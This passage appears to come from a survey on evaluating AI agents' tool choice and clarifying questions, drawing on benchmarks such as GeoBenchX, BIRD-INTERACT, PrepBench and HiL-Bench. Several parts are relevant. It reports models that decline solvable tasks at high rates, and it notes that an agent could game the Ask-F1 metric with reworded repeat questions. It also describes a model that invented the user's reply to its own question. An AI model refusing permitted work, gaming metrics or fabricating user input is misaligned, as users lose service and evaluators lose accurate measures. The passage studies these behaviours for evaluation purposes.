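*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) tests tool choice in map analysis. It gives agents 23 tools for loading, filtering, combining and mapping data, plus `reject_task`, which declares a task unsolvable. Of the 202 tasks, 98 resemble the others but are unsolvable with the tools and data supplied. The instructions forbid asking the user for clarification, so the agent must solve each task or decline it.

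| Model | Correct on solvable tasks | Correct on unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% |

Models that were good at declining unsolvable tasks tended to solve fewer of the solvable ones. The two rates need to be reported separately, because an agent that declined every task would get at least 98 of the 202 right, or 49%. Of the seven models tested, only GPT-4o did better than that overall, with about 51%. These models are old and their scores are out of date, but a new benchmark with many unsolvable tasks would also need to report the two rates separately.

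### More than one valid route

The main objection to trajectory measures is that a task can have several good solutions, which is also why Anthropic advises against requiring fixed steps. An agent that subtracts returns in its query and never calls `run_python` fails an exact match even if its answer is correct. Larger tool catalogues make this worse because they allow more combinations.

In *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 16 tools and 103 tasks that involved analysing environmental maps of Spain and Portugal. A run passes only if the agent calls every expected tool and meets the other requirements, such as correct figures, required words in the answer and a limit on the number of steps. Calling extra tools doesn't by itself make a run fail. The results include an F1 score for tool choice, but it doesn't affect whether a run passes.

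Claude Sonnet 4 did best, passing 61.7% of the tasks. Of 1,429 failed runs, 68% were classed as "tool missing". Diaz-Ireland and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models fail mainly by not calling the right tool. This seems to contradict MCP-Atlas, where all tool-related causes account for 37% of failures, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, models and scoring rules. GeoNatureAgent records only the first check that a run fails, and it checks for missing tools first. A run that skips an expected tool and also reports a wrong figure therefore counts only as "tool missing".

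One task asks whether Murcia or Córdoba is better suited to storing carbon dioxide. The reference solution calls `compare_areas` once and gets 68.5% and 68.4%. Every model failed, and most runs never called `compare_areas`. But the catalogue also has `analyze_area`, which returns the same kind of figure for one area. An agent that called it once for each province should get both numbers and would still fail, so the 68% may include runs in which the agent had the evidence it needed.

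The step limit can matter just as much. In a set of extra comparison tasks, the agent had to call `analyze_area` several times because `compare_areas` did not cover the data. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 83% of these runs if going over the limit didn't count as a failure, and none if it did. Changing the agent's instructions also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the main set of tasks from 26% to 48%.

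One way to answer the objection is to give credit for equivalent calls. Krechetova and Kochedykov wrote several reference solutions for some tasks and asked three model graders whether the agent's solution was equivalent in meaning to any of them. One task compares water use in African countries with and without "significant" railway networks. An agent could map both, or choose a threshold for "significant" and compare the two groups, or decline because the request is too vague. The best grader gave the same score as a human in 91% of 44 sampled tasks, and the other two in 86% and 82%. But the researchers also tuned the graders on those 44 tasks, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

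*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) also used a model to judge whether a call was functionally equivalent to the expected one. In almost 5,000 simulated workplace tasks, Kimi K2.5 made about 60% of the required calls correctly but averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow. An agent can apparently follow the right general plan and still get many individual calls wrong. The validation is weaker here because Kimi also wrote the tasks and simulated the tools, and no humans created or graded the scenarios. Some of the 40% of calls counted as failures may therefore be errors in the answer key.

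### Judging a run without a reference path

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, evaluate agents without a reference trajectory. Their method, TRACE (unrelated to TRACER), stores every tool call with its inputs and result in an "evidence bank". A model grader then uses the bank to judge three things.

The first is efficiency. When the final answer is correct, the grader selects the smallest part of the evidence, E_min, that is enough to support it. Efficiency is |E_min| / |E|, where E is all the evidence. Suppose the sales agent had used the right year but still searched the web. The bank would hold seven results, and if the grader found only the web search unnecessary, efficiency would be 6/7 = 86%. An agent that subtracted returns in its query could score 100%, because there is no list of expected tools to compare it with.

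The grader also checks whether the agent's reasoning at each step follows from the evidence gathered so far, and counts unsupported statements as hallucinations. In the run with the wrong year, if the agent wrote that it had the fiscal-year totals, the grader could catch the mistake because the bank would show a query for calendar years. TRACE counts even correct knowledge from the model's memory as a hallucination, so it would flag the agent that typed in remembered figures from the acupuncture study.

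The third measure, adaptivity, scores how an agent responds when a tool fails. The agent gets 1 if it tries a sensible alternative and 0 if it repeats the failed call or gets stuck.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took correct trajectories from a benchmark of general tool use, mostly involving images, and had GPT-4o reorder the steps and insert flaws such as unnecessary calls and invented facts. They kept a trajectory only if three models considered it valid. A human who checked a sample agreed with 98.79% of the models' verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, TRACE identified unnecessary steps with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the trajectory without an evidence bank. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, gained more, rising from 55.7% to 70.5%. On a second dataset, the evidence bank made almost no difference for the larger models.

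The test supports TRACE on the flaws it contains, but flaws that a model inserts on request may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. The alternative trajectories contained the same calls in a different order, so they show that TRACE doesn't penalise a harmless change of order, but not that it can judge two different methods, such as subtracting returns in the query and subtracting them in Python.

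Still, TRACE shows differences between models with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen 72B all had overall accuracy of 52–53% on the original benchmark. After a tool failed, GPT-4.1 and Qwen adapted about 80% of the time, while o3-mini adapted 63% of the time. The figures depend on the grader, and o3-mini's ranged from 55% to 68% across the four graders.

### Should the route affect the score?

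*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei position paper presented at the language-technology conference EACL, argues that evaluators should check how an agent reaches its answers, above all in fields such as medicine, finance and law. An agent that skips a required check may answer correctly one time and wrongly the next, and an evaluator who looks only at answers won't notice the skipped check.

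One proposal is to give every task a compliance checklist. Experts write yes-or-no questions about the process, and a model grader answers them from the full trajectory. The compliance score is the share of questions answered "yes", and a weighted version gives risky omissions more weight. A checklist for the sales task might have four questions with a weight of 1 and a fifth, on whether the query covered the fiscal year, with a weight of 4. The run with the wrong year would fail only the fifth question, scoring 4/5 = 80% unweighted but 4/8 = 50% weighted. The checklist solves one problem with F1, which penalizes an extra search but not the wrong year.

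The trial used only 20 web research tasks, 15 from an existing benchmark, GAIA, and five new ones. In one task, the agent had to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a certain race. GPT-4.1 found the correct total and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but gave a wrong answer. On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini had a compliance score of only 44, compared with 70 for GPT-4.1 mini, but solved six tasks to GPT-4.1 mini's five. Compliance and accuracy therefore measure different things. The best grader agreed with human annotators on 96–98% of the checklist questions, and the worst on only 74% for the new tasks.

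GPT-4.1 lost its points in the Formula 1 task because it added the numbers itself instead of running code. Gritta and colleagues defend the penalty by saying that the checklist required running code, whether or not it was necessary. A checklist can therefore limit agents to a single reference path again. Experts also have to write the checklist and revise it as tools change.

Bandi and colleagues instead score only the final answer. Each MCP-Atlas task has a list of facts that the answer should contain. A model grader gives 1 for a fact that is present, 0.5 for one that is partly there and 0 for one that is missing, and the run passes if the average is at least 0.75. For the sales task, the list might contain four facts, namely the 10% rise, the two totals and the missing month. The agent that made a needless web search would still pass if it used the right year, while the agent that used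 the wrong year would fail however well its calls matched the reference. An answer that gives the other three facts but doesn't mention the missing month would score 0.75 and just pass.

This rule allows for unexpected methods, but it can't distinguish a sound analysis from a lucky one. It works best when the agent cannot guess or remember the answer. Bandi and colleagues use reference trajectories to check that their tasks depend on tools and to diagnose failures, but never to decide whether a run passes. Keeping trajectories out of the pass decision seems the better default for data analysis too, where many different queries can produce the same correct number. An evaluator can still require a particular step if skipping it would be a fault even when the answer is right. For example, a bank might require its agent to take exchange rates from `fetch_exchange_rates` and fail any run that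 used a remembered rate, even a correct one.

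## When does a request need a clarifying question?

Unlike most tool calls, a call to `ask_user` interrupts a person. An agent that asked the manager about the year, returns, rounding and chart colour would rarely misread her request, but she would soon stop using it. Evaluators therefore have to decide which questions were worth asking before they can grade an agent's questions.

### Requests that an agent can resolve by itself

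Nearly every request leaves something out. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) treats most of these omissions as a sensible way to divide the work between speaker and listener. For example, someone who asks for "the highest mountain" doesn't add "in the world" because the listener can infer it.

To answer a question about data, a system must choose a specific calculation and the exact data to apply it to. Gomm and colleagues call a request "cooperative" if the user's words, with reasonable inference, lead to at least one valid choice of both, and "uncooperative" if they don't. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is cooperative, although the system must decide which years to include and which months count as summer. "What is the average temperature?" is uncooperative, because nothing in it suggests a place.

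A cooperative request is unambiguous if the user's words and common conventions settle everything, as in a request for the highest mountain. It is ambiguous if the system has to choose among a few reasonable options. For example, the "relationship" between two variables could mean either of two standard measures of correlation. Only unambiguous requests have a single correct answer, so only they can test calculation alone. Ambiguous requests can test whether the system makes a reasonable choice, and uncooperative ones can test whether it notices that it can't answer.

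Gomm and colleagues then sampled up to 500 questions from each of 15 datasets of questions about tables, and had GPT-5 label them. An expert who reviewed 148 of the labels agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a question was unambiguous, although seeing the model's label first may have raised that figure. Unambiguous questions made up a small share of the datasets, especially those with complex analyses, such as DAEval. Most of the datasets accept only one answer, so their ambiguous questions have the same problem as those in BIRD and Spider.

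The result for DAEval is surprising because the constraints in its questions are meant to leave only one answer. The standard GPT-5 applied probably explains the result. GPT-5 was instructed to imagine a researcher who has access to every table in the world and cannot ask any questions. By that standard, a question about passengers' fares is ambiguous if it doesn't identify the passengers. In DAEval, the agent receives the file along with the question, so which passengers are meant is clear.

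Under the same instructions, "last year" counts as specified and "the company's revenue" as ambiguous. The reverse is true for the sales manager, because the agent works with one company's database, where the company is clear but "last year" has two meanings. To judge whether a request needs a clarifying question, an evaluator therefore has to know what data and documents the agent has, as well as how the request is worded.

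Under this framework, the manager's request is cooperative but ambiguous. The agent could pick a reasonable year and definition of sales and continue. The framework doesn't measure how much damage a wrong choice would do.

### BIRD-INTERACT: removing information from clear requests

One way to know what an agent should ask is to start with a clear request and take something out. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, did this with database tasks for which they already had the correct SQL query. The tasks contain three main kinds of ambiguity:

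- **Vague intent.** The request mentions "elderly people" without giving an age. In milder cases the goal is clear but a detail, such as the number of decimal places, is missing.
- **Missing knowledge.** The agent can look up specialist terms in a collection of definitions, but annotators have removed some entries. In one task, "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which in turn depends on two other measures. With the entry for AVS gone, the agent can't connect the term to the data.
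- **Gaps in the environment.** Important fields in the database are empty for some records, and the request doesn't say how to treat them.

In BIRD-INTERACT, an interactive database benchmark, annotators added ambiguities to requests and checked that each task was unsolvable without the clarifications and solvable with them. They linked each ambiguity to the part of the correct query that resolves it, and a language model playing the user draws on that part when it answers. *ABISS* (2026), another interactive database benchmark, adds kinds of problem request that BIRD-INTERACT does not cover, including cases of conflicting knowledge. HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents stop to ask, calls a gap that only a person can fill a "blocker".

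The full set has 600 tasks, with an average of 3.9 ambiguities per task. A lighter set has 300 tasks with simpler databases but an average of 5.2 ambiguities. In the full set, 410 tasks are business analysis and 190 involve managing the database, for example by changing records. Every task has two parts, and the user sends the follow-up request only after the agent has solved the first part.

Huo and colleagues test models in two modes. In the conversational mode, the model follows a fixed script in which it may question the user before writing its query. It may ask up to three more questions than the task has ambiguities. In the agentic mode, the model decides when to read definitions, inspect the database, try a query or ask the user. Each action uses up part of a budget of 6 + 2m + 2p, where m is the number of ambiguities and p is the user's patience, normally 3. A task with two ambiguities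 therefore normally has a budget of 16.

| Model | Conversational: first request | Conversational: both | Agentic: first request | Agentic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |

Analysis tasks were much harder than database management tasks. In the agentic mode, GPT-5 solved the first request in 58% of the management tasks but only 16% of the analysis tasks. Its poor result in the conversational mode seems to come from the questions it asked. It did significantly better when Huo and colleagues gave it the questions and answers from another model's conversation and had it write only the query.

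These scores reflect both the difficulty of asking and the difficulty of writing long queries. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by keeping only the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. That left 171 of the 300 lighter tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 22.8% of them without asking and 74.3% when it could ask. These percentages are not comparable with the original scores, which include the tasks that the filter removed.

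The 22.8% also shows that some of the "necessary" clarifications weren't necessary, since the model found the right result without them. Even when it could ask, 40.4% of all tasks ended with a correct result although the agent had left at least one annotated ambiguity out of its questions. Li, Gong and colleagues think these results rest on silent assumptions, which would have failed if the user had meant something slightly different. Some probably do, but in other cases the ambiguity may have had one obvious resolution, or the agent may have found the answer in the database, so no question was needed.

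Li, Gong and colleagues also told the agent how many questions to ask. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But when the agent asked ten, about half of its questions were about minor details or things the simulated user had no information about.

### PrepBench: finding ambiguities in existing requests

Ambiguities that experts insert on purpose may differ from those that people leave by accident. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing requests in a public series of weekly data-preparation exercises. In its 306 tasks, an agent cleans, reshapes and combines tables before anyone analyses them. In the sales example, joining the orders to their returns would be data preparation.

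To find the ambiguities, Xu and colleagues first obtained code that produced the correct output for each exercise. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the request to make it clear, and a coding model tried to solve the task from the rewritten request alone. If its output was wrong, the researchers checked whether the rewritten request was still ambiguous and, if so, revised it. Finally, they compared the original request with the clear version and listed each place where the original allowed several readings, along with the intended reading and the code that implemented it.

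| What is unclear | Share of ambiguities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | 16.8% | "Sales" could mean the amount sold or the number of sales |
| What a term means | 34.7% | "High-value customers" has no threshold |
| How to treat special cases | 48.5% | "Charge $5 for fragile items and charge $3 for orders of $100+" could mean a fee of $5, $3 or $8 for a fragile order of $150 |

An agent's clarifying questions are graded with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its questions that address a listed ambiguity) and recall (the share of listed ambiguities that its questions cover). If a task has four ambiguities and the agent asks five questions that cover two of them, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 44%. The ten models scored between 34.5% and 51.4%. An agent may ask up to 2.5 times as many questions as there are ambiguities, so it can ask about everything,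 but doing so lowers its precision.

Ambiguity made the final tables much less likely to be correct. GPT-5.1-Codex, the best model, produced the correct output for about 30% of the ambiguous requests without asking questions, 54.9% when it could ask, and 85.3% when it received clear versions. DevStral 2 used more than 95% of its allowed questions and gained 20 percentage points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. The models were worst at detecting ambiguity about which columns to use to join tables, because they often treated their own choice as the one the user intended.

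PrepBench's F1 gives every ambiguity the same weight, although some may not affect the result. For example, the rule about "orders of $100+" is slightly unclear about whether an order of exactly $100 counts. That matters only if the data contain such an order, which the agent can check without asking the user.

Some evidence on what users leave out of their requests comes from deep research agents, which search the literature and write reports instead of analysing tables. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which one of three junior researchers reworded a request after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version included information that the first lacked. Of these first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% a precise term and 33% a preference about the answer. The manager's "last year" would count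 as a missing limit.

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the requests in three benchmarks. The agents' reports met the users' needs less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. An evaluator who checks only whether the evidence supports an answer will miss this kind of failure, because an agent can have good evidence for an answer to the wrong question.

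### What is a question worth?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each missing fact matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, covers planning, not data analysis. In the 43 tasks, an agent schedules vehicles, assigns staff or makes similar plans from incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that the records lack, such as that a driver finishes early. The agent can question the operator before it submits its first plan.

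Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a driver has to finish early. A fast plan costs 100 but is impossible if he does. A safer plan costs 120 and works either way. The fast plan risks failing completely, which counts as a loss of 1. The safer plan risks only being 20% more expensive than necessary, a loss of 0.2. If these are the only two plans, the regret from not knowing about the driver is 0.2, the loss that even the safest plan may incur. In symbols:

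Δₕ(S) = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_{S∪{h}})}

Here h is the uncertain fact and S is the set of other missing facts the agent has already learned. θ_S is the planning problem without h, and θ_{S∪{h}} is the same problem with h. ℓ is the loss of a plan x, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. The formula takes the larger of each plan's two losses, then finds the plan for which it is smallest. If the regret is 0, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, and asking about it can't improve the decision.

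A fact can affect the outcome and still have no regret if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit, but the best recipe stays the same. Regret also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task with two vehicles, the time when vehicle 1 must return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that also knows all the other hidden facts.

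To test whether agents can tell which facts matter, Tang and colleagues added "twins", which resemble the relevant facts but change nothing. In the task with two vehicles, the records list the wrong return deadline for each. Correcting vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan, but correcting vehicle 2's doesn't. An agent that asks about everything will uncover both deadlines equally often.

| Model | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Questions per task |
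|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0.6 |

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins, so their questions only weakly favored the relevant facts. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Across all 43 tasks, 58–98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models received every fact at the start.

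These tasks are harder than many real conversations because the rules let the operator answer only questions about specific things. An agent that asks "Are there any other constraints?" learns nothing, though a real dispatcher would probably respond by mentioning the driver.

Tang and colleagues also compared human operators with simulated ones. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator, a language model with a single set of instructions, left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. The agent's first plan failed more often with this simulator than with people (48.5% of runs against 32.9%), but its final plan failed slightly less often (6.1%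 against 7.6%). Tang and colleagues then built a simulator that imitates the human replies, leaving out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it for the main test of the four models.

The same reasoning works for the sales request. The two years and the two definitions of sales give four possible answers:

| | Net of returns | Gross |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year | +10% | +6.5% |
| Calendar year | −4.4% | −4.0% |

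The loss here is the gap, in percentage points, between the change the agent reports and the one the manager wanted. If it is clear that she wants net sales but not which year, choosing the wrong year gives an error of 14.4 points and the wrong sign. If she means the fiscal year but it is unclear whether to subtract returns, a wrong choice gives an error of 3.5 points. For the calendar year, that error is only 0.4 points. The colour of the chart changes none of the figures, so choosing the wrong one causes no loss. The agent should therefore ask about the year. Whether it should also ask about returns depends on which year she means, although she could easily answer both questions in one reply.

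An evaluator could do this calculation before the test by running the reference query under each reading. If the result is the same under every reading, the evaluator would not mark the agent down for not asking. An agent could do the same check before interrupting the user, if the extra queries take little time and compute.

Regret is an imperfect measure of a question's value because it ignores how likely each reading is. If managers at this company mean the fiscal year 98 times out of 100, always assuming the fiscal year gives an average error of only 0.02 × 14.4 = 0.3 points. The agent might reasonably skip the question unless a rare mistake would have serious consequences. Past conversations can help the agent judge which reading is likely. In *Learning to Retrieve*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave a database agent a memory of earlier tasks, including facts it had learned from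 users. On BIRD-INTERACT, the agent solved more tasks in fewer steps with the memory than without it.

### Can the agent state its assumption instead?

Gomm and colleagues recommend that systems tell the user how they interpreted a request, so that the user can correct them. In the sales example, the agent could go further and answer under both readings: "Net sales rose 10% in the fiscal year but fell 4.4% in the calendar year." The manager gets what she needs without replying. A grader would be unreasonable to fail this answer because the agent didn't ask.

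Stating a single assumption is weaker. If the agent writes "Net sales rose 10%, assuming you meant the fiscal year," the manager can ask for the other figure, but only if she notices the assumption. She may also copy the 10% into a presentation and leave the assumption out. Stating one assumption seems acceptable when the other reading would give 9.8%, but not when it would show that sales fell.

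Answering under every reading becomes impractical as ambiguities add up. Four ambiguities with two readings each give 16 answers, and the PrepBench tasks with more than 15 ambiguities would give over 32,000. The agent can shorten the list by leaving out readings that barely change the result. But when it lacks a definition, as with the missing AVS score, it has no list of readings to shorten. Stating an assumption is also a poor substitute for asking when the agent is about to delete or change records, since the user may not read it until after the agent has acted.

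The agent also has to notice that it is making an assumption. Wen and colleagues found that deep research agents struggled to recognise missing information and, even when they did, often continued without asking. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a related problem in engineering design, where an agent had to mark which parts of its specification it had assumed. Letting it ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings but led to 45 questions on tasks that were fully specified. When the agent could ask only about items it had marked as assumed, the unnecessary questions stopped, but three designs that had been right became wrong. In those three, the agent had marked the relevant items but didn't ask about them.

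Current scoring rules mostly ignore stated assumptions. BIRD-INTERACT and PrepBench test the result against one intended reading, so an agent that chooses another fails even if it says what it assumed. Li, Gong and colleagues count an ambiguity as addressed only if the agent asks about it, so a stated assumption is treated the same as an unstated one. For analyses that only read data, it would be fairer to give full credit to an answer that gives a labelled result for each important reading, and partial credit to one that clearly states a single reasonable assumption. An unlabelled "+10% or −4.4%" should get no credit, because the manager couldn't tell which figure answered her question.

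## How is the decision to stop and ask scored?

When the sales agent calls `ask_user`, the trajectory records the question, the moment the agent asked it and the manager's reply. An evaluator can grade this call like any other. It is harder to grade an agent that should have asked and didn't, because there is no call to inspect.

### What happens during a pause

The agent calls the ask tool with its question as the input. The harness stops the run, saves the messages and results so far, and shows the question to the user. When the user replies, the harness loads the saved state and passes the reply to the model as the result of the tool call. LangGraph, LangChain's software library for building agents, sets no fixed limit on the wait.

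When LangGraph resumes after a question, it restarts the block of code that contains the pause, so anything in that block before the question runs again. If a developer put a database query before the question in the same block, the query would run twice. An evaluator who penalises needless calls should therefore check whether the model or the harness repeated the call. Running a query twice does little harm, but a step that adds a record would create a duplicate. The data may also change during a long pause, and LangChain advises developers to read outside data again before the agent acts on it.

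An agent can pause to get approval or to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's software for developers, Claude pauses for approval when it tries to use a tool that the developer's rules don't allow automatically, for example to delete files. It pauses for clarification when it calls a tool named `AskUserQuestion`. Both stop the run in the same way, but only clarification depends on the model detecting that it lacks information. Evaluators should count the two separately, because many approval requests in a run may show only that the developer wrote strict rules.

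Stopping is the right result when the user has asked for an approval step. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites, with a language model playing 44 different users. In a hiring task, one user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent, MiniMax M3, stopped before sending the offer. The simulated user rated it 5 out of 5, but the automatic check failed the run because no offer had gone out. Stops that the user had requested made up 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points.

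For clarification, a grader can log five things:

| What to log | In the good sales run |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent asked | Yes |
| When | After it described the tables and before it queried them |
| What | Which year, and sales before or after returns |
| How often | One call that covers two points |
| Whether it used the reply | The query covers the fiscal year and subtracts returns |

To score whether an agent stopped to ask, an evaluator has to check that it waited for the user's answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a 2026 study of a model trained to ask questions, found that the model sometimes wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it, without giving the user a turn. An evaluator who counted question marks would wrongly record that the model had stopped. The evaluator also has to confirm that the agent could ask. In Anthropic's software, helper agents started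 by the main agent can't use `AskUserQuestion`, so their failure to ask isn't evidence of poor judgement.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 463 ambiguities in 211 tasks for agents that search the web. They scored separately whether the agent noticed each ambiguity, whether it asked for the right information, and whether it then got past that point in the search. Grading only the questions that agents asked would have ranked Qwen3.6-Max first of the 11 models, because 94.7% of its questions asked for the right information. But it asked only 0.07 questions per task and answered only 12.3% of the tasks correctly, compared with 43.1% for the best model.

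### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice that they need a person's help. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, introduced it in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* in April 2026. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks are text-to-SQL tasks from BIRD, and the other half are coding tasks. Annotators removed or obscured information to create 1,131 blockers, usually three to five per task.

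| Type of blocker | Share of all blockers | Share in SQL tasks | Example from the SQL tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | 45% | The request asks for "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | 41% | "Early days of the platform" could mean almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | 13% | The request is about northern California but names schools in the south |

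Each blocker must meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, arise naturally from the task, make a correct result impossible until someone resolves it, and have one exact answer. The agent must also be unable to find that answer in the files, guess it, or infer it from the answer to another blocker. For example, annotators may not hide the number of times a program should retry a failed connection if that number is three, because an experienced developer would guess three.

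Elfeki and colleagues then tested models on every task. A task qualified if models passed it no more than 5% of the time without the ask tool, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given the answers to all clarifying questions at the start. A task that meets both conditions is hard mainly because the agent has to ask. Human reviewers then checked the tasks in five or six rounds. They also checked the reference queries, which matters because Jin and Zhu found so many errors in BIRD.

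These conditions make failures easy to interpret, but they exclude many ordinary requests. The manager's request has four readings, so an agent that picked one at random would be right 25% of the time, far above the 5% limit. HiL-Bench therefore leaves out situations in which a guess often works, which is probably when an agent is most likely to guess.

Most blockers appear only after the agent starts work. In the sales example, the agent learns that the database supports two kinds of year only by reading the column descriptions, and that a month is missing only by running a query. Elfeki and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the ask tool but no way to look at the database. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request. The experiment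 covered only one model, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a test in which the agent must ask all its questions at the start would measure something different.

### How Ask-F1 works

A fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question the agent asks with the task's list of blockers and with sample questions about them. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question".

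Let Q be the set of questions that the agent asked and Q_rel those that the Llama model judged relevant. Let B be the set of blockers in the task and B_addr those that the agent's questions resolved. Then:

precision = |Q_rel| / |Q|

recall = |B_addr| / |B|

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions in a task with five blockers and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 4/5 = 80%. Only four of its questions were relevant, so its precision is 4/50 = 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%, whereas a plain average would be 44%.

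The sales request has two gaps, the year and the definition of sales. Suppose the agent asks whether the manager means the fiscal year, later asks that again in other words, and then asks what colour the chart should be. Two of its three questions are relevant, so precision is 2/3 = 0.67. It resolved one of the two gaps, so recall is 1/2 = 0.50. Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57.

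Agents with opposite faults can get the same Ask-F1 score. An agent that hardly asks might have 100% precision and 29% recall, while one that asks far too much might have 29% precision and 100% recall, yet both score 45%. Evaluators should report precision and recall alongside Ask-F1, as Elfeki and colleagues do.

Ask-F1 also doesn't always match the task result. HiL-Bench tasks are meant to be unsolvable until every blocker is resolved. An agent that asks four questions, each resolving a different one of five blockers, scores 89% but should fail the task. An agent that resolves all five with 50 questions scores only 18% but can pass. Ask-F1 also doesn't measure how the agent uses the replies. If the sales agent asked about both gaps and then queried the calendar year anyway, its Ask-F1 would still be 100%.

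### Where Ask-F1 can mislead

In the sales example, the repeated question about the fiscal year raised the agent's score. Had the evaluator counted it as wasted, precision would have been 1/3 and Ask-F1 0.40. The published formula penalizes irrelevant questions but not repeats of relevant ones, although Elfeki and colleagues write that the metric's structure prevents agents from gaming it by asking a flood of questions. If all 50 questions in their example were rewordings of the same four good questions, precision would be 100% and Ask-F1 would rise from 14.5% to 89%. When they trained a model to ask better questions, they subtracted points for repeats. An evaluator could similarly penalize repeats in the metric by calculating precision as the number of blockers resolved, instead of the number of relevant questions, divided by the number of questions asked.

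Bundled questions have the opposite problem, because HiL-Bench credits a question with at most one blocker, even if it covers several. In the good sales run, the agent asked about the year and returns together. HiL-Bench would credit only one of them, for an Ask-F1 of 0.67, and the agent would have to ask again to reach 1, although most managers would rather be interrupted once. Anthropic's tool lets Claude put up to four questions in one call, so a company that used it would have to decide whether to count calls or questions.

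Like PrepBench's F1, Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. An agent that asks only about the year gets the same score as one that asks only about returns, although getting the year wrong shifts the answer by 14.4 percentage points and getting returns wrong shifts it by at most 3.5. Equal weights are defensible in HiL-Bench, where any unresolved blocker should make the result wrong. In a company's own test set, where some gaps hardly matter, the evaluator could weight recall by the size of the possible error. Asking only about the year would then give a recall of 14.4 / (14.4 + 3.5) ≈ 80% instead of 50%.

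The score also depends on the Llama model that judges relevance. On a sample labelled by people, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. Elfeki and colleagues consider rejecting a valid question a more serious error than accepting an irrelevant one, but the model makes it more often. Each such rejection lowers the agent's precision and withholds the answer it needs. If an agent asks one good question about each of four blockers, and the model accepts each with a probability of 91%, the chance that it accepts all four is 0.91⁴, or about 69%. At 85%, the minimum that Elfeki and colleagues allow for a single task, the chance is about 52%. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but this lowers its precision further.

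The judge also rejects any sensible question about a gap that the annotators missed. For example, the sales agent might ask how to treat the month with no data, but the judge will mark that question irrelevant if the evaluator's list contains only the year and the definition of sales.

### Coverage and redundant questions

Another approach is to check whether the agent had everything it needed when it answered. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, did this with AskBench, which has 800 dialogues based on questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removed details from the question in half of them, and in the other half it added false claims that the agent has to correct. Each dialogue has a list of points to resolve, and the agent must answer by its third turn.

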